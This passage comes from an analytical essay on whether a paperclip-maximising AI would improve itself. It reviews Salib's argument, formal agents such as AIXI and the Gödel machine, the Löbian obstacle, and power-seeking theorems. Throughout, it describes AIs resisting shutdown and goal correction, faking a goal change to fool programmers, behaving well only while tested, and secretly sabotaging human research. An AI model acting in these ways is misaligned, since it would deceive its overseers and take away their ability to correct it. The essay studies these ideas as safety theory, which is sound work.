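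The first answer doesn't apply to an AI that values all clips equally. The second is a real difficulty, but the AI can limit it, for instance by giving each copy a short task and deleting it afterwards. An AI that manages a factory and has 50 copies checking invoices runs little risk of the copies rebelling.

Salib treats faster hardware as a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement. But he points out that the AI would have to take many real-world steps to get it, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, and that humans might notice. He adds that great speed could itself produce new goals. If somebody emulated a human brain and ran it extremely fast, other people would seem almost motionless to the emulation, which would face choices very unlike the original person's.

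The point about semiconductor factories applies only to an AI that needs better chips than anyone sells, not to one that can rent more servers. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster will certainly choose different means. For example, it might stop negotiating with suppliers because each conversation feels as if it takes months. But this is only a change of plans, and something else would have to make it stop wanting paperclips.

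An AI may also have an option between adding servers and training a new mind, which is to expand its own abilities. In *truepath's shortform*, truepath raises the same puzzle as Salib, and someone replies that this is probably much easier to do safely than creating a new kind of intelligence from scratch. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, urges future AI systems to turn down such work, and a detailed reply explains why they might not need to. An AI as good at research as a top human could study both its own program and the one that trained it. It could choose its own training material and approve each step. The methods that produced it would also be the best then known, so other AIs made with them would tend to resemble it.

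These are guesses, and resemblance by no means guarantees the same goal. But the AI could sensibly start with the changes that seem safe, such as making more copies of itself and adding computing power, and use the extra capacity to work out which riskier changes would preserve its goal.

### Which ability comes first

A danger can deter an AI from improving itself only if the AI has noticed it, and the AI has no need to hold back once it can align its successors. Salib therefore looks at three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk, and aligning an improved version. If it gains no two of them at the same time, an AI could acquire them in six orders.

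| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, stops when it sees the risk, resumes when it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
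| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will probably see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align successors last. He expects AI abilities to grow fairly continuously, so that AIs generally solve easier problems before harder ones, and he argues that solving each of these problems involves solving the one before it. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a stronger AI might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be good at machine learning research. Building a capable AI that is aligned is one way of building a capable AI, and apparently a rare one, so an AI looking for it would probably find many ways to build unaligned ones first.

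Salib finds the same order among people. Most can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He first posted the paper in May 2023 and uses GPT-4 as his example of a current AI. GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might be dangerous, but it didn't seem very good at machine learning research.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say in it, because they will be able to see the danger but not yet remove it. Humans would then have a chance to solve alignment first. Whether such a plateau has appeared depends on how AI systems that already help to build their successors behave. On a podcast from Lawfare, which published the paper, Salib said that where an AI sees the risk first, the danger of recursive self-improvement is "somewhat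 lower" than in the standard story.

Salib also has an argument for readers who think another order is more likely. If AIs could align their successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. Humans can already improve AI, so they ought to solve alignment soon too. If AIs could align their successors before they even saw a risk, alignment would have to happen without anybody trying, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent mind arrives at the same moral principles. He thinks either would be good news, though the second only if those principles match human values.

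The first half of that argument assumes that the AI and its makers face the same alignment problem, but the paperclip maximiser's problem may be easier. An AI could learn to pass on its own simple goal, or find a method that works only for small changes to itself, without showing anyone how to make an AI care about human beings.

Salib also excludes AIs that have no model of their own goals. He accepts that people might use such narrow systems to improve AI, and considers this a serious danger, but doesn't count it as self-improvement in the relevant sense. The exclusion makes it much easier to argue that any self-improving AI would see the risk. It also means the argument doesn't cover a program that rewrites its own code because somebody told it to.

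### The odds a maximiser would accept

An AI might understand the risk and still decide to take it. Salib predicts that it would wait until it had solved alignment, and *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* says it would insist on a guarantee. A maximiser doesn't need a guarantee, because it compares expected utilities.

Take the factory that makes 1,000 clips a day and has 1,000 days left. If the agent carries on as it is, it makes a million clips. If it stops production for 100 days to improve itself, output rises *m* times for the remaining 900 days, provided its goal survives the change. Let *p* be the probability that the goal survives, and suppose that the agent makes no clips at all if it doesn't. The expected number of clips is *p* × *m* × 900,000, which is more than a million when

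*p* > 1.11 / *m*.

An agent that only counts clips would therefore accept doubled output if its goal had more than a 56 per cent chance of surviving. The threshold falls to 11 per cent for tenfold output and 1.1 per cent for hundredfold output, so for a hundredfold gain the agent would build a successor that was almost certain not to keep its goal. For Gans's power specialist, *p* is zero, so no multiplier is large enough.

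The threshold drops further if the agent can undo a failure. Suppose it can test the new version in isolation and go back to the old one if the goal has changed, losing only the 100 days. It should then try to double its output if the chance of success is above 11 per cent. But a successor clever enough to recognise the test might behave well until it was over, and the agent would be wrong to treat such a failure as harmless.

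Repeated improvement compounds the risk. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that when a system revises the process by which it chooses its successors, somebody has to recheck any earlier guarantee. It also lists the fate of goals over long chains of such revisions as an open question. Suppose that each round doubles output and has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the goal, and ignore the time it takes. After 14 rounds the goal is more likely than not to have been lost, and after 50 it has about an 8 per cent chance of having survived. Yet each further round still raises the expected number of clips by 90 per cent, so an agent that maximises that number would keep going.

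That result depends on the agent's utility rising without limit as it gets more clips. An agent with the bounded utility function from earlier has a utility of 0.999 at a million clips and can never reach 1. Once it has a million clips, it would refuse even an infinite improvement unless its goal had a better than 99.9 per cent chance of surviving. Salib's prediction fits this bounded agent very well, but the usual open-ended paperclip maximiser is among the agents it fits worst.

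### What changes if the agent can wait

The calculation so far offers the agent a single chance to improve itself. It might do better to keep making clips while it, or somebody else, works out how to build a successor safely. Suppose that after *w* days it will be able to make the same improvement with no risk to its goal, and that production carries on as normal until then. The improvement still takes 100 days. Going ahead at once is now worthwhile only if the goal is at least this likely to survive:

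| Days until a safe improvement is possible | Probability needed to go ahead now, if output doubles | Probability needed to go ahead now, if output rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Never | 0.56 | 0.011 |

If the agent can wait 100 days, the threshold for hundredfold output rises from about 1 per cent to 89 per cent. The agent would gain a great deal from the improvement either way, so hurrying saves it only 100 days, which isn't worth risking everything for.

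A longer future makes the agent even more cautious. With a million days left instead of a thousand, it would go ahead at once only if its goal had a better than 99.99 per cent chance of surviving. The length of the future is the main reason for an AI to improve itself, as Omohundro thought, but it is also a reason to take a few months to do so safely.

Salib's argument is strongest here, because he predicts that AIs will pause self-improvement rather than give it up for good. During the pause, the AI has good reason to work on alignment, though for its own benefit. An AI called Agent-4 is in this position in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. In a passage that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, it has to work out how to align its successor, Agent-5, with itself.

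But waiting is attractive only if the agent faces little risk in the meantime. If there is an even chance that humans will shut it down at the end of the 100 days, and it could prevent this by starting now, the threshold for hundredfold output falls from 89 to about 45 per cent. If shutdown is certain unless it starts now, the threshold falls to about one in 900. An AI that expects its makers to replace it next month therefore has much less reason to wait than one that expects to run for a century. An AI that is short of time might instead try to get more. Another reply to Manheim's essay describes a scenario in which an AI arranges an alarming accident and blames it on a different AI, so that governments slow down research while it finishes solving alignment for itself.

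### Whether AIs could hold back together

Many people see the dangers of advanced AI and build it anyway, partly because they expect their competitors to. AIs might do the same, but Salib thinks they would find it easier than humans to stop. At first very few AIs would be able to improve themselves, and if there was only one, it would have no competitors. If there were several, they could show each other their code to prove their intentions, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could predict the copy's choice from its own.

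He also suggests that the situation may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same, so trust alone would be enough. The AIs could build that trust by showing each other their code, but only if they can read one another's goals in it, which Salib notes may itself be a hard problem. Much the same problem stops them from checking their successors' goals, so AIs that could solve it might no longer need to hold back.

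To be safe, these AIs would also have to stop humans from building stronger ones. Salib suggests that they could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware and produce false results to mislead them. He presents this partly as good news, since it might save humanity from building a superintelligence that nobody can control. But AIs with their own goals would then be secretly deciding what people could build.

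A pact of this kind fails if even one capable AI doesn't care what its successor wants. In the forum discussion of *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025), faul_sname imagines 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a more capable successor because it wouldn't serve their goals, but the hundredth builds it anyway. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of being indifferent, the chance that all of them hold back is about 95 per cent with five agents and about 37 per cent with 100. Salib's hope thus depends on the number of agents staying small, and he accepts that humans would probably keep making more.

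KvmanThinking objects that any agent with a goal would care whether its successor shared it, so an indifferent agent would be very unusual. That holds for a maximiser with a fixed goal about the world, but faul_sname means a language model running in a loop with some tools and a user's task. Asked to speed up some AI training code, such an agent will normally do so without checking whether the AI trained with it will become a rival. Developers may also prefer their AIs to be indifferent in this way. *Alignment Pretraining* includes a test question in which a model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The answer marked as aligned is to choose the developers' goals, even though the model's own may not survive.

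An AI may not get to decide whether to build a successor. Josh Snider, replying to KvmanThinking, accepts that an AI like the fictional Sable might become dangerous before it could safely build one, but expects developers to have AIs do the work as soon as they can. Manheim argues that this gives AIs even less reason to cooperate, because the model that does the work isn't improving itself and the company will discard it once the next one is ready. He reports no case of a deployed AI refusing on such grounds. However, one reply to his essay describes a tabletop exercise in which the players playing misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the result.

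Manheim concedes that a company could punish refusals or keep trying until its AI complied. A subtler pressure, according to another reply, is that developers favour AIs that are productive at research, and an AI is more productive if it believes that current alignment techniques will probably work on its successor. Training could therefore produce AIs that understand Salib's argument and agree that a misaligned successor would be a disaster, but are sincerely and wrongly confident that their own successors will be aligned.

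## Formal agents that can rewrite themselves

Gans and Salib argue from what AIs will probably be like. Other researchers have defined ideal agents exactly and proved how those agents would respond to a chance to rewrite themselves, although the best-known ideal agent never gets that chance.

### AIXI, a maximiser outside its own world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as it can in a world it doesn't know at first. In each cycle, it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. In the broadest version, it considers every world a computer could simulate and gives each one a weight. Worlds that fit its observations badly lose influence. To choose an action, it predicts the rewards of sequences of actions up to some horizon, averages the predictions over all those worlds, and takes the first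 action of the best sequence. If its reward in each cycle is the number of paperclips made in that cycle, it is a kind of paperclip maximiser.

AIXI can act on the world, but it can't change the rule by which it chooses its actions, because its definition places that rule outside the world. It also has nothing to gain from thinking faster, since it generally needs unlimited computing power for every observation. It could still build ordinary machines to cut wire, but it couldn't plan to build its equal. In their slides on *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the worlds AIXI considers can't contain other systems as powerful as itself. This is because a computer can simulate each of those worlds, but no computer can run AIXI. They regard this as a fundamental flaw in an account of ideal learning.

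AIXI therefore maximises without improving itself, so self-improvement is not part of the definition of a maximiser. This shows little about agents that anyone could build. Hutter also defined a version with limits on the length and running time of the programs it considers. In each cycle, this version may have to run every suitable program up to the maximum length, and with a maximum of only 100 bits there could be about 10³⁰ of them. Its method is fixed, although it would gain enormously from a better one.

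### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that can replace any part of its own software. Its program initially has two parts that run in parallel. One interacts with the world, possibly badly. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function that accounts for computing time.

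The searcher tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of carrying on with the present program.

The machine then hands control to the rewrite, which may change anything, including the searcher and the axioms.

Under this rule, the machine passes up a small improvement if taking it would block a likely larger one. Suppose it finds a rewrite that would raise output from 1,000 clips a day to 1,100, but would stop it from finding another rewrite, due tomorrow, that raises output to 2,000. Continuing to search includes the chance to find the better rewrite, so switching now has lower expected utility, and the machine can't prove otherwise as long as its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites that the rule allows globally optimal, but they are optimal only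 relative to the machine's initial axioms and searcher, and a cleverer searcher might have found something better.

Some of Schmidhuber's examples fit the usual picture of self-improvement. A machine that knows it will last 100 years might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware. If it received no reward in those ten years, the earlier break-even formula implies that the new hardware would have to raise its yearly reward by more than about 11 per cent. But in a world where the best plan is to repeat one rewarding action for ever, as quickly as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. For example, a Gödel machine in a paperclip factory with a single button could remove most of its own intelligence in order to make more paperclips.

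The demand for proof makes the machine very cautious. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some good rewrites because it can't prove they are improvements. It may also take far too long to find the proofs that exist. The initial searcher divides its time among programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs much smaller shares. If the program it needs consists of 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program. A rewrite could speed up the search, but the initial searcher would first have to find that rewrite.

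### Why a proof-seeking agent struggles to trust its successor

For Salib's AI, the danger is a successor with a different goal. An agent that relies on proof has a problem even when its successor has the same goal and reasons in the same way.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, meaning that the paperclip factory will keep running. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. The agent can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work them all out it would hardly need the successor. *Vingean reflection* compares the agent to the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, who couldn't predict its moves but had good reason to believe that it would try to win, because they knew how it searched for them.

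The agent needs a general argument of the same kind:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. It will use the same axioms as the agent.
3. Whatever those axioms prove is true.
4. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the third step. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove *X*, then *X* is true", it can already prove *X*. An agent that could prove the third step for every statement could prove every statement, including that it is safe to melt down the factory.

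The easiest case is where *X* is "0 = 1". Since 0 doesn't equal 1, the sentence "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "this system can't prove that 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Löb's proof for other statements uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *X* be any statement, and let *L* be the sentence "if the system can prove *L*, then *X*". If the system could prove *L*, it could also prove that it had done so, and together these would prove *X*. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if *L* is provable, *X* is provable too. Now suppose it also accepts that if *X* is provable, *X* is true. It can then conclude that if *L* is provable, *X* is true. But that is *L*, so the system has proved *L*, and *X* follows.

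Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found this obstacle when they tried to model agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains their result: an agent can prove a successor's reasoning trustworthy only if the successor uses a strictly weaker system than its own. One could arrange systems in a chain so that each can prove the next one consistent. But this is a poor kind of self-improvement, because each successor can prove less than its maker, and an agent that starts with the tenth system from the bottom can hand over only nine times.

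The problem could affect a Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites can't undo the benefit of the first rewrite, because the proof that justifies the first has to cover all the changes that follow from it. But if the new program keeps searching for proofs from the same axioms, the machine may have to prove that acting on those future proofs will turn out well. Simple changes may avoid this difficulty. For instance, a machine that doubles the speed of one subroutine might make the same later rewrites it would have made anyway, only sooner.

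In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) treat the wider task of reasoning reliably about far more intelligent future versions of oneself as part of aligning a self-improving AI with human interests. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a partial remedy in a theorem prover, software for constructing and checking formal proofs. One level of the system adopts a strong extra assumption that lets it trust the level inside it. The inner level can't use the same assumption to trust a further level, but Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method so that a system can use such reasoning several times as it replaces itself.

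An agent can also stop demanding proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and it sketches results in which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. The paperclip maximiser belongs with these agents because it acts on probabilities. Löb's theorem therefore rules out the most obvious way for an agent to be certain about its successor, but it doesn't give every maximiser a reason to refuse to build one.

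Requiring a proof can still make sense when the property to be proved is modest. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each change, and thinks progress in verification and language models has made this worth revisiting. It is much easier to imagine a proof that a new version of the factory software never runs the cutter with its guard open than a proof that the new version will lead to more clips.

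### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues leave proof aside and ask what a perfect maximiser would do if it could change its own goal at will. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other picks the utility function or policy that the agent will use in the next step. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after any possible history. An ordinary learning program doesn't count as modifying its policy, because a single policy can already specify how to respond to whatever the program learns.

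Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. This utility is multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, once for every step of delay, so later steps count for less. The highest possible total is 1 / (1 − γ), which an agent would get if every step had a utility of 1.

Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and π its present policy, and let *u*′ and π′ be the ones it picks for the next step. *Q* is the value that the agent places on an action, and E stands for the expected value. The three kinds of agent differ in how they calculate *Q*:

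- Hedonistic: *Q* = E[*u*′ + γ*V*′]. The agent scores the result of its action with the new utility function. *V*′ is the value of all later steps, each scored by whatever utility function the agent will have by then.
- Ignorant: *Q* = E[*u* + γ*V*(π)]. The agent scores everything with its present utility function, but *V*(π) is what the later steps would be worth if the present policy stayed in charge. It takes no account of the fact that a change will affect what it does.
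- Realistic: *Q* = E[*u* + γ*V*(π′)]. The agent also scores everything with its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that the new policy will make the later choices.

Suppose a factory can make at most 1,000 clips a day, and making 1,000 scores 1. The agent has only enough steel to make 600 a day, which scores 0.6. With γ = 0.9, making 600 clips a day for ever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent can also make today's clips and adopt a utility function that scores every day as 1, whatever happens. Suppose it then leaves the machines idle.

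| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts ten points of future satisfaction, although the factory will stop tomorrow. The realistic agent counts only today's clips, because it knows that nobody will make any afterwards. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might wreck its own goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues think the hedonistic agent is the most worrying. Once it is satisfied whatever happens, it might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop.

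Everitt et al. (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by its original utility function. Adopting a policy that did worse after some possible observation would have a lower value than keeping the current policy, so an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The same reasoning applies to each later step. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent which changes itself only for a definite gain would not change its utility function. The later theorem also covers agents that may make changes they are indifferent about.

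This supports Omohundro's claim that a rational agent will protect its goal, but adds the condition that the agent must foresee the effects of a change and judge them by its present goal. It doesn't support the claim that a maximiser will make itself more capable. In this model, the agent already acts perfectly and its computing uses no time or resources, so no rewrite can get it more paperclips.

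An agent that keeps its goal can still be bad for everyone else. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what they wanted, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out signal tampering, because it covers only changes to the agent itself.

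### How a small error can grow

No real agent optimises perfectly, and a small imperfection can matter a great deal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but let the agent make slightly bad decisions. Their main assumptions are these:

- At the start, the agent's choice may fall short of the best available value by up to ε, but no further.
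- The agent can make any change to itself at any time.
- Changes to the agent's software neither affect the world directly nor add to or subtract from its utility.
- Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, later steps count for less by a constant factor γ, and the process has no final step.
- No human can step in to correct the agent.

They then ask how bad things could get in the worst case. By step *t*, the agent's expected future value, measured from that step onwards, may have fallen by as much as

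min(ε / γ^(*t* − 1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially with time. The second is the most that there is to lose.

Suppose the factory can now run at full capacity, so every day could score 1 and, with γ = 0.9, the whole future is worth 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 on the first day, about 0.1 on day 23 and about 1 on day 45. From day 67 it is 10, so the agent could lose the entire value of its future.

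Suppose the agent installs a program that makes 1,000 clips a day for 66 days and then shuts the factory for good. On the first day, the agent discounts the lost clips to 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so installing the program counts as an acceptably small mistake. On day 67, the loss is the full 10. An agent that stays within ε of the best choice every day, and can't replace its policy, would never shut the factory, because doing so on day 67 would be far too large a mistake. The danger comes from handing the decision to a program that doesn't have to stay within ε.

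Other kinds of error don't build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or a discount factor that is too low. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whatever the date. If its beliefs are wrong by 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. The ability to modify themselves doesn't raise these agents' worst-case loss, because they still choose the best action by their own, mistaken standard and so have no reason to install a version that does worse by it.

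The result limits what can be guaranteed, and most agents might do much better. It is also a problem only for someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. The first-day agent has lost less than 0.01 by its own measure. But designers might give an agent a discount factor to make its calculations manageable, and still want the factory running next year. The theorem also doesn't cover a maximiser that counts every clip equally, whenever it is made. Tětek and colleagues leave undiscounted goals over a finite time for later work, along with the question of whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

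Unlike a perfect agent, a bounded agent can benefit from improving itself, but it can also do itself lasting harm by trying.

### A maximiser that gives up its goal to survive

All these results assume that the world doesn't react to changes in the agent's code. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a scenario in which it does.

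A paperclip maximiser of less than human intelligence works out that it would make more clips if it were cleverer, and improves itself. When it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and they would know that. So it instead changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It later includes the rest of humanity and makes its code easier to read so that people can see the change is real. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

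The agent makes the first change because it expects the change to lead to more paperclips. Suppose it could make 1,000 clips a day for 1,000 days. If it keeps its goal, there is a 90 per cent chance that the programmers will turn it off at once, so it expects 100,000 clips. If it changes its goal, they leave it running, but it spends half its effort on their wishes and makes 500,000. The change is therefore worth 400,000 clips by its original utility function.

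Changing its utility function can be rational for the maximiser if other agents treat it differently depending on that function and can at least partly observe it. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that what the agent observes can't depend on its self-modifications. Without that assumption, a realistic agent, which judges outcomes by its present goal and predicts the future correctly, can find that the best way to get paperclips is to stop wanting only paperclips.

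The agent would do even better if it could fool the programmers by only pretending to change its goal. If a pretence has probability *q* of fooling them, and they turn the agent off when it fails, pretending yields an expected 1,000,000 × *q* clips. That beats a real change if *q* is above 50 per cent. The maximiser therefore gives up part of its goal only if the programmers can read its code well enough to catch most lies. The programmers should also worry that the agent could make a real change but hide a program that later restores its old goal. In the story, the reformed agent spends considerable resources searching itself for such a program.

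A series of changes to an agent's goal, each sensible at the time, can end very badly by the original standard. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving half weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because peace will bring enough thumbtacks to outweigh, by their shared goal, having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making the first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal, but that condition would have made it a less reliable ally for the thumbtack maximiser.

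How much of its original goal the agent gives up depends on how strong its rivals are. Among many equally matched rivals, each barely able to survive, every agent gains a little by caring more about being a good ally and a dangerous enemy. Miller and colleagues expect almost all of the original goal to disappear in this case, unless the agents can agree to limit the competition. They think the agent would probably always give paperclips some weight, because it would have accepted only changes that it expected to lead to more clips. An agent that quickly becomes the most powerful in its world doesn't need to reassure anyone, so it would probably keep its original goal.

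## The power-seeking theorems: what an already optimal agent does

A maximiser that already follows the best plan has nothing to gain from thinking better. If such an agent would still resist shutdown or take other people's resources, self-improvement can't be the reason. Several researchers have tried to prove when an optimal agent would do these things.

The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. The proofs assume a world with a finite number of states, where the agent's action in each state determines the next one, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent maximises its total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Turner and colleagues ask which actions would be optimal for most reward functions, rather than for a particular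 one.

### Counting goals at a fork

Suppose the AI in a factory can either accept shutdown, which leaves the factory idle for good, or stay on and choose one of three permanent outcomes: a warehouse full of paperclips, thumbtacks or staples. It cares only about which of these four outcomes it ends up with.

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown is optimal in the six where the idle factory gets the 4, and staying on is optimal in the other 18.

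Other rewards give the same kind of result. If an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping the idle factory's reward with the paperclips' reward makes paperclips best, so the AI stays on. Repeating the swap restores the original assignment, so every assignment that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours staying on. Shutdown therefore can't be best under more assignments than staying on. In this example it is best under fewer, because another 12 assignments give the reward of 4 to thumbtacks or staples. With 99 possible outcomes on the larger branch, shutdown would be best under only one assignment in a hundred.

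The general theorem applies only if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns every option on the smaller branch into an option on the larger. The agent must also have no other route into either branch.

The agent has to care about the future too. If γ is 0, it looks only at the next state, and each branch has one next state, so neither has an advantage. An agent at the other extreme maximises its average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions such an agent will avoid a state it can never leave if it could settle somewhere else instead. They apply this to Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other permanent outcomes, so most reward functions make it optimal not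 to die straight away.

### What "most" and "power" mean

"Most reward functions" has a special meaning here. Rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states produces a set of reward functions. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, in every such set, it beats its rival on at least as many functions as its rival beats it. This counts possible goals without measuring how likely anyone is to build an agent with each one.

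The power of a state *s* is the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the best total reward available from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the AI gets the reward for an idle factory, which averages ½. If it stays on, it can pick the best of three outcomes, which averages ¾.

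Power differs little between two states if the agent can easily move back and forth between them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, two states can differ in power by at most 0.01 if the agent can move from either one to the other in one step. The theorems therefore matter most for choices the agent can't reverse, such as shutdown.

The definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average over goals. An option worth 10 under one goal in three and nothing under the others has a higher average than an option worth 2 under every goal, but the second option is better for two goals in three.

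The formula for power assumes a perfect planner, so it has no term for how well the agent thinks. The AI can't raise its power by rewriting its planning software, but it can by avoiding shutdown or acquiring more machines. The tendency to keep options open, which many people fear in a self-improving AI, is therefore present even in an agent whose thinking can't be improved. A weak agent might still have to improve itself before it could act on that tendency successfully.

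### Agents that fall short of the best plan

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that aren't optimal. Their version requires only that an agent be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal redirects its choices.

The factory example shows why this can be enough. Suppose a clumsy AI reaches its favourite end state 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over all 24 assignments, it shuts down 25 per cent of the time, as often as an optimal AI. Even an AI that always chose its least favourite end state would shut down under six of the 24 assignments. The swap works for all three AIs because each treats a reward the same way whichever state carries it.

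A satisficer need not follow this pattern. If it accepts any reward of at least 2 and always considers shutdown first, it will shut down under 18 assignments and stay on under six. Its choice depends on both its goal and the order in which it considers its options.

Real AIs also learn their goals, and many goals may be compatible with their training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. If the factory AI never faced a choice about shutdown in training, for example, its training might not determine how it ranks the four end states. *The Veto Variable* also cautions against applying results about optimal policies directly to trained ones.

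### Taking resources from a place the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to prove Omohundro's claim about resources without counting goals. In their model, the agent divides its resources among the separate regions that make up the universe, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to all of that region's possible states.

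Suppose that the factory AI cares only about clips in its own region and is indifferent to a nearby town. It can make 600 clips with its own steel, or 1,000 if it also has steel from the town. Every optimal plan then takes something from the town if three conditions hold:

- Taking the steel pays for itself. The AI gets back whatever equipment it uses, and gains something new.
- The AI can spare the equipment from its other work at the time.
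- The steel arrives when the AI needs it and is enough for a plan that beats the best one available without it.

The proof is that any plan that takes nothing from the town makes at most 600 clips, and the AI's utility function gives no weight to what happens to the town, so a plan that makes 1,000 clips scores higher.

A little concern for the town doesn't change this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the AI will still take something if the gain from using it elsewhere exceeds the difference in value, to the AI, between the best and worst states of the town. In this example the steel is worth 400 clips, so the AI takes it if that difference is worth 300 clips. If the difference is worth 500, whether the AI takes the steel depends on details the theorem doesn't cover.

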